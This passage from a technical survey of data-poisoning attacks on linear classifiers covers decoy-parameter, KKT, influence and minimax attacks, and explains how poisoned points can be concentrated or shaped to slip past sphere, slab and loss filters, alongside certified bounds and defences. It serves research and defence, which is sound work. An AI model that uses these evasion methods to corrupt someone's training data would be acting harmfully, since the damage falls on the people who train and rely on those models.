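The two-dimensional example from earlier, with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), r = 3 and s = 4, shows the effect. The attacker labels all the poison +1 and wants the lowest possible first coordinate:

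| Filter | Greatest distance from true mean | Lowest first coordinate | Loss under θ = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Data-dependent, ε = 0.05 | 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Data-dependent, ε = 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Data-dependent, ε = 0.3 | 4.8 | −1.76 | 2.76 |

At ε = 0.3, the attacker puts all the poison at about (−1.76, −2.98). This moves the positive mean from (2, 0) to (0.59, −1.12) and rotates the line between the means by about 23 degrees. Measured along the new line, the poison is just close enough to its own mean to pass, although its first coordinate is almost that of the negative class's mean. The sideways movement rotates the slab and also makes up for part of the forbidden movement towards the other class. With hundreds of features, the poison has far more room to move sideways, and r² can be much larger than s.

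### Four locations and a 7 × 7 matrix

The minimax theorem no longer applies when the filter depends on the data, because a mixture of two permitted attacks may fail the filter. The method for constructing the attack fails too. With a fixed filter, the algorithm could collect one bad point from each step, and all of them would pass together. With a data-dependent filter, each point passes only alongside the other points that shifted the means with it, so points collected from separate steps may not pass together.

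Steinhardt and colleagues therefore look for a whole distribution of poisoned points at every step. For a fixed θ, they seek the distribution π with the highest expected hinge loss among distributions whose points all pass the filter they themselves produce. As before, adding ε times this maximum to the clean loss gives an upper bound on M, but even unlimited computation may now leave a gap between this bound and the best attack. To obtain actual attacks, they draw εn points from each step's distribution and keep the most damaging set.

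The search only needs to consider distributions π on at most four points, even though π could spread over any number of points in 784 dimensions. Replacing two poisoned points that have the same label and margins below 1 under θ with their weighted average leaves the class mean, and therefore the filter, unchanged. For given means, the filter accepts a convex set, so the average passes too. The hinge loss is linear below margin 1, so the expected loss is also unchanged. The same argument applies to two points with the same label and margins above 1, where the loss is zero. Each class therefore needs at most one point with margin below 1 and one with margin above 1.

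A point below margin 1 cannot be merged with one above it without lowering the average loss. For example, margins of −1 and 3 have an average loss of 1, but a single point at their average margin of 1 has zero loss. A poisoned point with zero loss can still help the attacker by moving the class mean so that the harmful point passes.

It remains to find the four locations. Suppose for now that the weight on each is known. The estimated means are then fixed combinations of seven vectors, namely the four unknown points, the two clean class means and θ. Every quantity in the problem depends only on inner products between these seven. If μ̂ = αμ + βx + γx′, for instance, then the squared distance from x to μ̂ is

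‖(1−β)x − αμ − γx′‖²,

which expands into a sum of known coefficients times inner products such as ⟨x,x⟩ and ⟨x,μ⟩. The slab condition and the hinge loss expand in the same way.

This suggests treating the inner products as the unknowns. They form a symmetric 7 × 7 matrix G, called a Gram matrix, with 28 distinct entries. Six of these are already known because they involve only the clean means and θ. The filter conditions and the loss are linear in the other 22. The only other requirement is that G be positive semidefinite, meaning that cᵀGc ≥ 0 for every vector c. Every Gram matrix satisfies this, because cᵀGc is the squared length of a combination of the seven vectors. Maximising a linear function under these constraints is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

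The change of unknowns removes the nonconvexity that the rotating slab creates. In the two-dimensional example at ε = 0.3, the slab condition requires v to lie outside a disc, and that region is not convex. In terms of G, ‖v‖² is linear in the entries, so the condition becomes a linear inequality.

A solution G must also correspond to actual points. Each of the four points is the sum of a part in the span of μ₊, μ₋ and θ and a remainder orthogonal to that span. The point's inner products with those three vectors determine the first part. The four remainders span at most four more dimensions, so seven dimensions always suffice, and the image datasets have hundreds.

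The four weights are unknown, but they sum to 1, so they have only three degrees of freedom. Steinhardt and colleagues sample them at random, solve a semidefinite program for each sample and keep the worst result. This weakens the certificate slightly, because the random search might miss the worst weights and give a bound that is too low. With a fixed filter, every computed U(θ) is a valid upper bound.

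### How much the moving filter costs

At ε = 0.3, the attack raised the test error on MNIST-1-7 to 37%, compared with at most 4% under the oracle filter. The test hinge loss rose to 0.7, more than ten times its value when the filter used the true means. On Dogfish, the same method added 32 percentage points to the error. Almost all the poisoned points on MNIST-1-7 were at one location, far on the wrong side of the other class's mean, where the original slab filter would have rejected them.

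Koh and colleagues provide a separate measure of how much the moving filter matters, from an improved gradient attack on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3. The attack raised the error by 1.1 points when they optimized it against a filter fitted to clean data, and by 7.5 points when they updated the filter as the poison moved. Both increases are far below the 39 points they attribute to the semidefinite program. They suggest that their step sizes or starting points may have been poor, or that gradient search is weak at such high ε. Unlike the 2017 attack, theirs also had to keep pixel values in the valid range, which may account for some of the difference.

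The filter worked better against smaller amounts of poison. For ε up to 0.05, the worst training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.13, and Steinhardt and colleagues call the dataset safe at that level. A loss of 0.13 still allows an error of 13%, compared with 0.7% without poison, but it rules out a collapse like the one at ε = 0.3. Results on Dogfish were similar. The relaxed slab limit above, (1+t)(s + tr²), contains the square of t, which may explain why the danger grows so quickly.

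This reassurance covers only attacks in which every poisoned point passes the filter, a restriction that one reviewer wanted discussed further. The restriction does not matter with a fixed filter, because a rejected point has no effect on training. With a data-dependent filter, a rejected point can still do damage, because it counts towards the class mean before the filter removes it. If an attacker adds one email at distance 510 from the mean of a class with 50 clean emails, the estimated mean moves by 10. A sphere filter of radius 3 then rejects every clean email near the old mean and accepts whatever the attacker places near the new one. Koh and colleagues reply that the sphere would filter out such a distant point, but this protects the learner only if the filter recomputes the means after removing the point, or uses an estimate that a single point cannot move far.

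## From high training loss to high test error, 2018 to 2022

The 2017 minimax attack maximises a training loss that includes the poisoned points, so it can achieve a high loss without raising test error. Koh and colleagues found that this happens in practice when ε is small. They fixed this with one extra constraint and built two other attacks that target test error more directly.

### Poison that the learner never fits

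Take 100 clean emails with two features. Ninety have yx = (1, 0) and ten have yx = (0, 1), so θ = (1, 1) fits them all. The filter accepts any point whose yx lies in the diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±1), and the attacker adds 15 points. Without a penalty, and taking the shortest θ when several are equally good, training gives these results:

| Poison at yx = | Trained θ | Clean loss | Poison's share | Total | Error on clean emails |
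|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% |
| (0, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 10% |

No attack inside the diamond can force a total loss above 0.45, so the minimax attack is the one in the first row. It does no harm, because 90 emails keep the first weight at 1 and 15 points are too few to change it. The second attack forces less than half as much total loss, but its 15 points outnumber the ten emails that depend on the second weight, so the learner reverses that weight and misclassifies all ten.

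The first attack is also easy to detect. Its points have a loss of 3 while every clean email has a loss of 0, so a learner who trains once and discards the highest-loss points before retraining will remove the poison first.

Koh and colleagues ran the 2017 attack on the Enron dataset at ε = 0.03, using a version that handled whole-number word counts better than the original. Against a learner that filters out high-loss points, the attack raised test error from 2.9% to only 10.0%. They attribute the failure to the high loss of the poisoned points. The 10.0% error doesn't measure how much harm the attack would have done if those points had stayed in the training set.

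### Decoy parameters

The attacker in the example would do better to choose a target classifier first and then find poison that makes the learner select it. The classifier (1, −1) misclassifies 10 of the 100 emails but fits the other 90 perfectly, so a small amount of poison is enough. Koh and colleagues call the parameters of such a target classifier decoy parameters. The target should have a high test error, but its loss on the clean data must be low, because otherwise the learner will find another classifier with a lower total loss.

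Their recipe for finding decoys uses ordinary training:

1. Train a classifier θ_c on the clean data.
2. Select the test points on which θ_c has a loss of at least γ, and reverse their labels.
3. Add r copies of each to the clean data and train again. The result is a candidate decoy.

The reversed labels push the decoy towards mistakes on the test set, and the selection rule keeps the clean loss low. If a point's margin m is between −1 and 1, its hinge loss is 1 − m before the flip and 1 + m after it, so the two losses add up to 2. A point with a loss of 1.5 under θ_c therefore has a loss of 0.5 once its label is reversed.

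Now compare θ_c and the decoy on the enlarged training set, leaving the penalty aside. The decoy has the lowest total loss there, and its loss on the flipped points cannot be negative, so

clean loss of decoy ≤ clean loss of θ_c + (number of flipped copies / n) × (average loss of θ_c on them).

With 200 flipped copies, an average loss of 0.5 and Enron's 4,137 clean emails, the decoy's clean loss is at most 0.024 above the minimum. (The paper's appendix applies the threshold γ to the loss after the flip instead. Read literally, that would select the opposite points, for which this argument gives a much weaker bound.)

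The recipe produces many candidate decoys because γ and r can vary. For Enron, Koh and colleagues generated 99 and dropped any that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another candidate, which left 48. For IMDB they kept 18. The attacker builds an attack for each decoy and uses the most damaging one. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), which restates these methods in terms of target parameters, points out that their success depends on the choice of target.

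### One more constraint

The repaired minimax attack runs the 2017 algorithm on a smaller feasible set. Every poisoned point must now also satisfy

ℓ(θ_decoy; x, y) ≤ τ,

with τ = 0.25 in the experiments. For the hinge loss, this means that the point's margin under the decoy must be at least 0.75. The margin is linear in x, so the constraint cuts the feasible set with a flat boundary, and finding the worst point remains a matter of minimising a linear function.

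At each step the attacker now picks a point that the current classifier fits badly and the decoy fits well. The learner can lower its loss on such points by moving towards the decoy. If it reaches the decoy, the poisoned points have low loss and pass the loss filter.

In the example, with τ = 0, the constraint excludes the corner (−2, 0), where the decoy's loss is 3, and keeps (0, −1), where that loss is 0. The highest total loss the attacker can force drops from 0.45 to 0.2, but the total now comes from clean emails.

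### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that if the filter is fixed and accepts a convex set of inputs for each class, any set of poisoned points can be replaced by copies of two distinct points, one per class, that produce the same classifier. The new set is never larger than the old one, though the numbers of copies may be fractional.

The proof uses the optimality condition, in which the poison appears only through the sum of sᵢyᵢxᵢ. Recall that s is 1 for a point with margin below 1, 0 for a point with margin above 1, and anything in between at margin 1. For the poisoned points labelled +1:

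- Let S be the sum of their sᵢ. If S is 0, these points have no influence and the attacker can drop them.
- Otherwise, replace them with S copies of their weighted average, (1/S) Σ sᵢxᵢ. The filter accepts this point because its feasible set is convex.
- Every point with a positive s has a margin of at most 1, so the average does too, and each copy can have s = 1.
- The S copies then contribute S times the average, which is exactly the old sum.

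The same replacement works for the label −1. The old θ̂ still satisfies the optimality condition, and it is the only classifier that does because the penalty makes the objective strictly convex. S is at most the number of points replaced, so the replacement never makes the attack larger.

For instance, let θ̂ = (0.25, 0) and take three poisoned points labelled +1 at (0, −2), (2, −2) and (4, 0). Their margins are 0, 0.5 and 1. If their values of s are 1, 1 and 0.5, then 2.5 copies of (1.6, −1.6) have the same effect as the three points.

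The proof assumes that the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the summed loss when the number of points changes. If the learner averages the loss instead, an attacker who needs half a point less must still add that half point at a margin of 1 or more, where its hinge loss is zero. The argument for logistic regression is similar, with each point weighted by the slope of its loss. An attack on an SVM with K classes needs at most K(K − 1) locations, or 90 for the ten digits.

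Concentrated poison is also harder to detect. A filter that removes isolated points misses a poisoned point that has dozens of copies. A filter that removes high-loss points is also less likely to remove them, because the learner reduces its training loss more by fitting a cluster than by fitting a single stray point, and points it fits have low loss. The learner could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

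### Solving for the poison directly

With a decoy θ in hand, the attacker can ask which points would make it the learner's solution. Let g be the average subgradient of the clean loss at θ, and let the attacker place a fraction ε₊ of poison at x₊ with label +1 and ε₋ at x₋ with label −1. The attack minimises

‖(1+ε)λθ + g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖²

subject to

- ⟨θ, x₊⟩ ≤ 1 and −⟨θ, x₋⟩ ≤ 1;
- ε₊ + ε₋ = ε;
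- both points pass the filter.

The first pair of constraints keeps both margins at 1 or below, so that each point contributes its full hinge-loss gradient at θ. (In the printed paper, the second constraint has x₊ where it should have x₋, and the factor 1+ε is missing, which matters little at ε = 0.03.) If the minimum is zero, θ satisfies the learner's optimality condition and training returns it exactly. Koh and colleagues call this the KKT attack, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum.

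In the single-point attack described earlier, one enormous vector was enough to cancel the effect of the clean data. Here the filter limits the length of x₊ and x₋, so the attacker needs many copies of these points and even then may not cancel that effect.

For fixed ε₊ and ε₋, the expression inside the norm is linear in the two points, so the problem is convex if the filter's feasible set is convex. If ε₊ and ε₋ also vary, the problem is no longer convex in this form, because they multiply the points. Koh and colleagues therefore try seven splits of the poison between the classes, train on each result and keep the one with the highest test error.

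In the two-feature example, let (1+ε)λ = 0.02. At the decoy (1, −1), the penalty and the ten emails with yx = (0, 1) pull the second weight up with strength 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. The attacker cancels this by placing the 15 points at yx = (0, −0.8), since 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The learner then returns exactly (1, −1), where each poisoned point has a loss of only 0.2.

The attacker doesn't need to reach the decoy. In the experiments, an attacker who aimed for a decoy with very high test error and fell short sometimes did more damage than one who reached a decoy with modest test error.

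### The gradient attack with a smoothed hinge

Koh and colleagues also improved the 2012 gradient attack. Their version, the influence attack, moves the poisoned points in the direction that raises the test loss fastest, then projects them back onto the feasible set. It needs no decoy and optimises only two distinct points, with the labels and the number of copies fixed in advance.

It is hard to predict how θ̂ responds when a training point moves. The standard formula uses the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. But the hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, at margin 1. H is therefore just λ times the identity matrix, and the formula ignores the points at margin 1, which keep θ̂ from moving.

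For this calculation only, the attack replaces the hinge with

δ log(1 + exp((1 − margin)/δ)).

With δ = 0.1, the smoothed loss is 0.07 at margin 1 and almost exactly 1 at margin 0. Its curvature peaks at 1/(4δ) at margin 1. Points near that margin therefore add large terms to H, and the inverse of H suppresses movement of θ in their directions. As δ shrinks, this effect approaches that of the projection P that Biggio and colleagues derived in 2012. The learner still trains on the ordinary hinge loss.

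Every step requires solving a linear system in H, which takes a lot of computation for large vocabularies. Like its predecessor, the search can stall at a local optimum.

### Five filters

Koh and colleagues tested the attacks against five filters:

| Filter | Discards points with |
|---|---|
| Sphere | a large distance from their class mean |
| Slab | a large displacement along the line between the class means |
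| Loss | a high loss under a model trained on all the data |
| Singular value | a large component outside the main directions of the data |
| Nearest neighbour | a large distance to their fifth-nearest neighbour |

Each filter learns its parameters from the mixture of clean and poisoned data and then discards 5% of each class. The learner uses one filter at a time and the attacker doesn't know which, so an attack's score is its lowest test error across the five filters.

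At ε = 0.03 the attacker adds 124 emails to Enron, less than 3% of the combined set. If all of them are labeled "legitimate", that class has about 3,020 emails and the filter discards 151, enough to remove all the poison if the filter ranks the poisoned emails as the most suspicious. If all of them are labeled "spam", that class has about 1,365 emails and the filter discards only 68. The 5% rule therefore gives the learner a reasonable chance of removing the poison, but that chance depends on the labels the attacker chooses.

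All three attacks use only points that satisfy the sphere and slab rules. The two that use decoys also limit the loss under the decoy, while the influence attack relies on concentration to pass the loss filter. All three rely on concentration to pass the last two filters.

For word counts, the attacker limits the expected squared distance from the class mean after rounding, so that rounded emails stay inside the sphere on average. The expected square of a rounded count rises linearly from one whole number's square to the next, so the limit becomes linear constraints that standard software handles well. The solutions also tend to be close to whole numbers before rounding. To keep the poison concentrated, the attacker uses each rounded email two or three times.

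### Enron and IMDB at 3% poison

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Repaired minimax | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The minimax attack took 28 minutes to process its first decoy, which already gave 23.0% error. The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one with a graphics processor. The two decoy attacks were faster mainly because they solve convex problems at each stage.

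Earlier methods did much worse. A version of the influence attack without concentrated points or the new rounding method could not raise test error above 11% on Enron against the loss and singular-value filters. An attacker who cannot change the features can do little against a filter. An adapted version of ALFA, the label-flipping attack, raised test error by only two percentage points, even though it faced just the sphere filter and could flip points from the test set.

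Koh and colleagues call the sphere filter essential, because without it the attacker can place points arbitrarily far away. The slab and loss filters each lowered the error by a few percentage points on Enron. The loss filter caught some emails whose loss had jumped when their word counts were rounded, for instance from 0.01 to 1 for a word with a large weight. The nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters did not affect the attacks' success.

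The ranking of the attacks may not hold without filters. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) tested influence, KKT, minimax and model-targeted attacks on linear SVMs with no additional defence, and found that the attacks performed similarly in most cases. Much of the gap between attacks in the Enron experiments probably comes from how well each one evades the filters.

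The minimax attack has an advantage over the other two attacks when there are more than two classes, because it chooses a label at every step. The other two require a search over how to divide the poison between classes, and the search time grows exponentially with the square of the number of classes. On all ten MNIST digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 15.2% against the sphere filter and to 13.7% against the loss filter.

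### Why a stronger penalty can help the attacker

Koh and colleagues tested whether regularisation, which limits the influence of any single point, defends against poisoning. They fixed poison designed for λ = 0.09 and varied the learner's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. Against the sphere filter, the error on Enron generally rose with λ.

Their explanation is that a learner with a strong penalty cannot fit both the clean data and the poison. For example, suppose every clean email has yx = (1, 0.2), the poison is at (−4, 0.2), and ε = 0.3. To keep the numbers simple, let λ include the factor 1+ε.

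- With λ = 0.04, the learner returns θ = (0, 5). Every point, clean or poisoned, has a margin of 1, and there are no errors.
- With λ = 1, the learner returns θ = (−0.2, 0.26). The clean margin is −0.148, so it misclassifies every clean email.

The second feature can classify all the points correctly, but its values are small, so using it requires a θ with a large norm. A strong penalty on the norm rules this out. The learner then relies on the first feature, where the poison has more influence on θ than the clean data does.

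The result also suggests that these attacks don't work by exploiting overfitting. If they did, a stronger penalty would have reduced the damage. But the result doesn't show that a weak penalty is safe. At λ = 0.009, error under the influence attack fell below 10%, while error under the minimax attack still reached 22%, though neither attack had been designed for that λ. A stronger penalty sometimes made the loss filter more effective because it changed the learner's classifier, so that some of the poison no longer had a low loss.

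Other experiments suggest the opposite. Koh and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Demontis and colleagues in which gradient attacks on image classifiers did more damage when the learner regularised less. Those learners had no filter and few training points relative to the number of features, with about 500 images in one task. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) calls the earlier literature ambivalent but, like Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, finds that regularisation significantly reduces the damage when the learner tunes it on trusted data.

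These findings are compatible because trusted data let the learner check whether a stronger penalty helps. In the Enron experiment the learner had no such data, and a stronger penalty often made the results worse.

### When the attacker knows less

The main experiments let the attacker see the test set. When Koh and colleagues removed this advantage and had the attacks use the clean training data in its place, the Enron error fell for all three:

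| Attack | Test set known | Test set unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Repaired minimax | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The influence attack lost the most, probably because it directly optimises the loss on the known test points. The other two attacks use the test set mainly to construct decoys.

The attacks also transferred to learners that trained differently. In one test, the learner made a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, which gets close to the minimum but does not reach it. In another, the learner used the logistic loss while the attacker designed the attacks for the hinge loss. All three attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably in both tests.

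The loss filter is sensitive to such changes because it depends on the classifier the learner trains. A point with low loss under the expected classifier can have high loss under a slightly different one, whereas a sphere filter accepts the same points whatever loss the learner uses. Koh and colleagues therefore advise attackers to choose points with an even lower loss under the decoy. A loss filter may work better if the attacker can't predict the training method, although this relies on secrecy.

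### The case for a bounded loss

A learner who could minimise the 0/1 error directly would be much harder to attack. Suppose the best classifier on the n clean points makes k errors. After the attacker adds εn poisoned points, that classifier makes at most k + εn errors on the combined data. The classifier the learner picks makes no more errors than that on the combined data, and so no more on the clean data. The attacker can therefore add at most ε to the clean training error, or 3 percentage points at ε = 0.03. Koh and colleagues state the same limit as η/(1−η), where η is the attacker's share of all the data.

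The same reasoning gives a much weaker bound for the hinge loss. The clean loss can rise by at most ε times the best clean classifier's average loss on the poison. If the filter allows a loss of 10 per point, the increase can be as much as 0.3, and without a filter there is no limit.

The ramp loss restores the better bound. It never exceeds 1, so poison can raise its average on clean data by at most ε, and it is at least as large as the 0/1 error. But the bound holds only if the learner finds the global minimum, which is not guaranteed because the ramp loss is not convex. Even approximately minimising the 0/1 error is hard in the worst case, though Koh and colleagues note that real data may be easier.

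They are sceptical that better outlier detectors will be enough. Even with a perfect model of the clean data, a defender cannot always stop an attacker from shifting the data's averages, because the attacker can add many individually plausible points that all shift the averages in the same direction. They see more promise in training methods that are provably robust.

### The 2017 certificates after the new attacks

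The 2017 upper bounds still hold. With a fixed filter, they apply to every set of points that passes the sphere and slab filters, including any set built from a decoy. The experiments are consistent with these bounds, since the influence attack had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.03. The 8% error on Dogfish does not contradict the fixed-filter bound, because the filters in that experiment were looser and used means computed from poisoned data.

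The 2017 method could not certify robustness to training-set corruption on Enron or IMDB. An attack using emails with whole-number word counts has since caused 23.7% error on Enron, which shows that the dataset is vulnerable, although the upper bound may still be too high.

The new attacks undermine one use of the 2017 method. Steinhardt and colleagues presented the upper bound and its matching attack as a quick way to assess a defence. When the two are equal, they give the worst training loss, but the test error of that attack can be far below the worst test error. In the diamond example, the bound and the attack agree at 0.45 and the attack causes no errors, while another attack makes the classifier mislabel a tenth of the emails. A designer who relied on the measured error of the minimax attack would call this filter safe. A low upper bound is still good evidence of safety, but the failure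 of one attack to cause errors is not, even if that attack maximises the training loss.

Koh and colleagues leave open whether decoys could also tighten the upper bounds. Adding the constraint for one decoy shrinks the feasible set and so reduces the upper bound, but the reduced bound covers only attacks whose points fit that decoy. A certificate would have to allow for every classifier the learner might end up with. Certifying the loss filter is difficult for a similar reason, because which points pass the filter depends on the classifier that the poison produces.

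## Which classifiers can be forced and which datasets resist, 2020 to 2023

The KKT attack of Koh and colleagues starts from decoy parameters and searches for poisoned points that make the learner return them. The attacker must fix the number of poisoned points in advance, with no guarantee that it is enough. Suya and colleagues removed this requirement. They proved that their attack brings the learner's classifier close to the target classifier, and they derived a minimum number of poisoned points that any attack needs to reach that target. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* then examined why some datasets resist every known attack while others are highly vulnerable.

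### One point at a time towards a target

Let θ* be the classifier the attacker wants. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Train θ_t on the clean data and all the poison added so far.
2. Find the feasible point with the largest difference ℓ(θ_t; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y).
3. Add that point to the poison.

As in the repaired minimax attack, the learner can lower its loss on such a point by moving towards the target.

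In the diamond example of the previous section, with 90 emails at yx = (1, 0) and ten at (0, 1), clean training gives θ = (1, 1), and the target is (1, −1). At the corner (−2, 0), which the 2017 attack would pick, both classifiers have a loss of 3, so the difference is zero. At (0, −1) the losses are 2 and 0, which is the largest difference in the diamond. Ten copies of this point balance the ten emails whose loss depends on the second weight, and an eleventh makes the learner return (1, −1).

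The largest difference is harder to find than the largest hinge loss, because it depends on two margins and is in general neither convex nor concave in x. It is still linear within each of the first two of these regions:

- where both losses are positive, it equals y⟨θ* − θ_t, x⟩;
- where only the current classifier's loss is positive, it equals 1 − y⟨θ_t, x⟩;
- elsewhere it is zero or negative.

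For each label, the attacker solves two linear problems and keeps the best result. The boundaries between regions are flat, so they add only linear constraints. For logistic losses, Suya and colleagues use a gradient search with random restarts.

### Why the learner approaches the target

The largest loss difference, D(θ, θ*), also serves as a measure of distance between θ and the target θ*. It is the maximum of ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y) over the feasible points. If it is small, θ's loss is at most slightly higher than the target's at every feasible point.

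A learner who retrains on everything seen so far is using a strategy that online learning calls follow the leader, which always picks the decision with the lowest total loss to date. Its regret is at least its total loss minus the target's total loss. Leaving the penalty aside and writing θ_c for the classifier trained on clean data, this gives

Σ D(θ_t, θ*) ≤ Regret(T) + L(θ*; D_c) − L(θ_c; D_c),

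with the sum over the T poisoned points. The smallest distance in the run is at most the right-hand side divided by T.

If the regret grows like √T, the distance falls as 1/√T, the rate in the paper's abstract. The SVM penalty makes the objective curve upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola, so the regret of follow the leader grows only like log T and the distance falls faster, as (log T)/T. The proof covers the best classifier found during the run, which may not be the last.

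The penalty also adds a term to the bound and divides it by a constant that, for unrestricted features, is at least 1 − λ‖θ*‖². The guarantee therefore weakens as the target's length approaches the limit of 1/√λ. It also weakens as the target's clean loss grows, which supports Koh and colleagues' preference for decoys with low clean loss.

### A minimum number of points

Suppose k poisoned points make training return θ*. Then θ* has the lowest total loss on the combined data, so for any rival classifier θ,

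L(θ*; D_c) + L(θ*; D_p) ≤ L(θ; D_c) + L(θ; D_p).

Moving the clean losses to the left and the poisoned losses to the right gives

L(θ*; D_c) − L(θ; D_c) ≤ L(θ; D_p) − L(θ*; D_p) ≤ k D(θ, θ*),

because no poisoned point can have a loss difference above D(θ, θ*). Hence

k ≥ (L(θ*; D_c) − L(θ; D_c)) / D(θ, θ*).

With the penalty, the numerator gains n(λ/2)(‖θ*‖² − ‖θ‖²) and the denominator gains (λ/2)(‖θ‖² − ‖θ*‖²). Every rival gives a valid lower bound, and the attack produces a new rival at each step, so the attacker can compute all the bounds and keep the highest. In the diamond example, the clean loss is 0 for the rival (1, 1) and 20 for the target. With D = 2, no attack can succeed with fewer than 10 points, and the attack above used 11.

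Suya and colleagues compared the two numbers for SVMs without an outlier filter. In Adult, a set of census records used to predict high or low income, the attacker wanted the SVM to misclassify everyone in one group of low earners.

| Dataset and goal | Points used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, one group | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| MNIST-1-7, 5% error | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST-1-7, 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
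| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 83 |

The attack is close to optimal on Adult. On Dogfish, either an attack with half as many points exists or the bound is too low.

The bound applies to one classifier, not to every classifier with the same error rate. The table's figure of 4,904 points is the minimum for a particular classifier with about 14% error. When Suya and colleagues chose a target with lower clean loss, 3,206 points were enough to come close to a classifier with 15.5% error. Certifying a dataset would require the minimum over all harmful classifiers, which this method does not compute.

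### Reaching a classifier and matching its errors

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a threshold that requires neither rivals nor retraining. For the hinge loss without a penalty, it follows from the inner-product step used earlier to bound ‖θ‖. If training returns θ*, the sum of sᵢyᵢxᵢ over all points, clean and poisoned, is zero. Taking the inner product with θ* turns each term into s times a margin, which never exceeds 1. The εn poisoned points therefore contribute at most εn, and

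ε ≥ −(1/n) Σ sᵢyᵢ⟨θ*, xᵢ⟩, with the sum over the clean points.

If the right-hand side is positive and the attacker can add any vector, this condition is also sufficient. With a filter, it is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

The threshold depends on the length of the target, but the target's predictions do not. For the 100 clean emails with yx = 1, the target θ = −1 gives each a margin of −1, so the attacker needs 100 points. The target θ = −0.01 misclassifies the same 100 emails but requires only one point. The single-point attack at the start of this report works because its target θ is very short.

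In logistic regression, a poisoned point can contribute at most about 0.28, compared with 1 for the hinge loss. The clean emails in the example pull against θ = −1 with a total strength of 73.1, so the attacker needs at least 263 points to reach that target. This contradicts the statement in *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) that one unrestricted point can make logistic regression return any target vector. One point can still reverse every prediction by aiming for θ = −0.005.

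A target that is out of reach offers little protection for another reason. Lu and colleagues attacked logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, using a target that lowers accuracy by 70.9 percentage points. By their threshold, no attack can reach it with ε below about 0.29. At ε = 0.1, their attack already lowered accuracy by 63.8 points, because classifiers on the way to the target were almost as bad. (Those poisoned images had unrestricted pixel values. Clipping them to the range of the clean data reduced the loss to 26.8 points.)

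### Defining the best possible attack

If every known attack on a dataset fails, either the attacks are weak or the dataset is hard to poison. To investigate which, *What Distributions are Robust* defines an optimal attack on a learner with no outlier filter. Without the filter, the set F excludes only invalid inputs, such as pixel values outside the permitted range.

For a given sample of n clean points, the optimal attack is the set of at most εn points in F that gives the trained classifier the highest error on the underlying distribution. For an attack on the distribution itself, the attacker chooses a distribution of poison on F and a weight δ of at most ε, and the learner minimises the expected clean loss plus δ times the expected loss on the poison. The paper proves that the error from the optimal attack on the sample converges to the error from the optimal attack on the distribution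 as n grows, provided the loss is strongly convex and the error changes smoothly with θ.

An optimal attacker loses nothing by using the whole budget, as long as F contains the clean data. If the best attack uses a weight δ smaller than ε, the attacker can fill the rest with copies of the mixture of clean and poisoned points that the learner already trains on. This multiplies the objective by a constant and leaves the classifier unchanged. The result gives a quick test of real attacks, and several failed it on Enron, where adding more poison made them less effective.

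### Two Gaussian classes on a line

The paper solves one case exactly, in which the data have a single feature x. The two classes are equally likely and follow normal distributions with different means and the same standard deviation σ. The classifier predicts the sign of wx + b, where w can only be 1 or −1. The attacker may use any x between −u and u with either label.

The best attack needs points at only two locations, x = −u with label +1 and x = u with label −1. It can do harm in two ways.

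Each poisoned point pulls on b with strength at most 1, however far away it is, so the total pull of the poison is at most ε. The boundary moves until the clean data exert an equal pull in the opposite direction.

If the class means are symmetric about zero and the attacker splits the poison equally, the poisoned points have an average loss of 1 + u under the correct sign of w and no loss under the wrong sign. The learner therefore reverses w when ε(1 + u) exceeds the clean loss added by reversing it.

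For σ = 1 and ε = 0.03, the formulas give:

| Class means | Clean error | Error after the best shift | Reversal requires u above | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 15.87% | 15.93% | 53 | 84.1% |
| ±2 | 2.28% | 2.36% | 96 | 97.7% |
| ±4 | 0.003% | 0.27% | 166 | 99.997% |

Wide separation relative to the spread keeps the error low after a shift and makes reversal harder. The last row has the largest added error because few clean points lie near the boundary to counteract the shift, but having so few points there also keeps its final error the smallest.

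When w is fixed at ±1, the size of the feasible set has an all-or-nothing effect. In the paper's simulations with w free to vary, distant poison points first shrink w, and the error rises gradually as u grows.

### Three measurements of a real dataset

To carry these factors over to many dimensions, the paper projects everything onto the weight vector w of the classifier trained on clean data:

- Separation (Sep) is the distance between the two class averages of ⟨w,x⟩.
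- Spread (SD) is the standard deviation of ⟨w,x⟩ within the classes, computed from the average of the two variances weighted by class size.
- Size is the largest value of ⟨w,x⟩ over F minus the smallest.

Sep, SD and Size all grow in proportion to w, so the paper compares datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Datasets with high values of both should resist poisoning.

An upper bound gives some justification. For the hinge loss, the error after the best attack is at most

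clean loss + ε(1 + Size).

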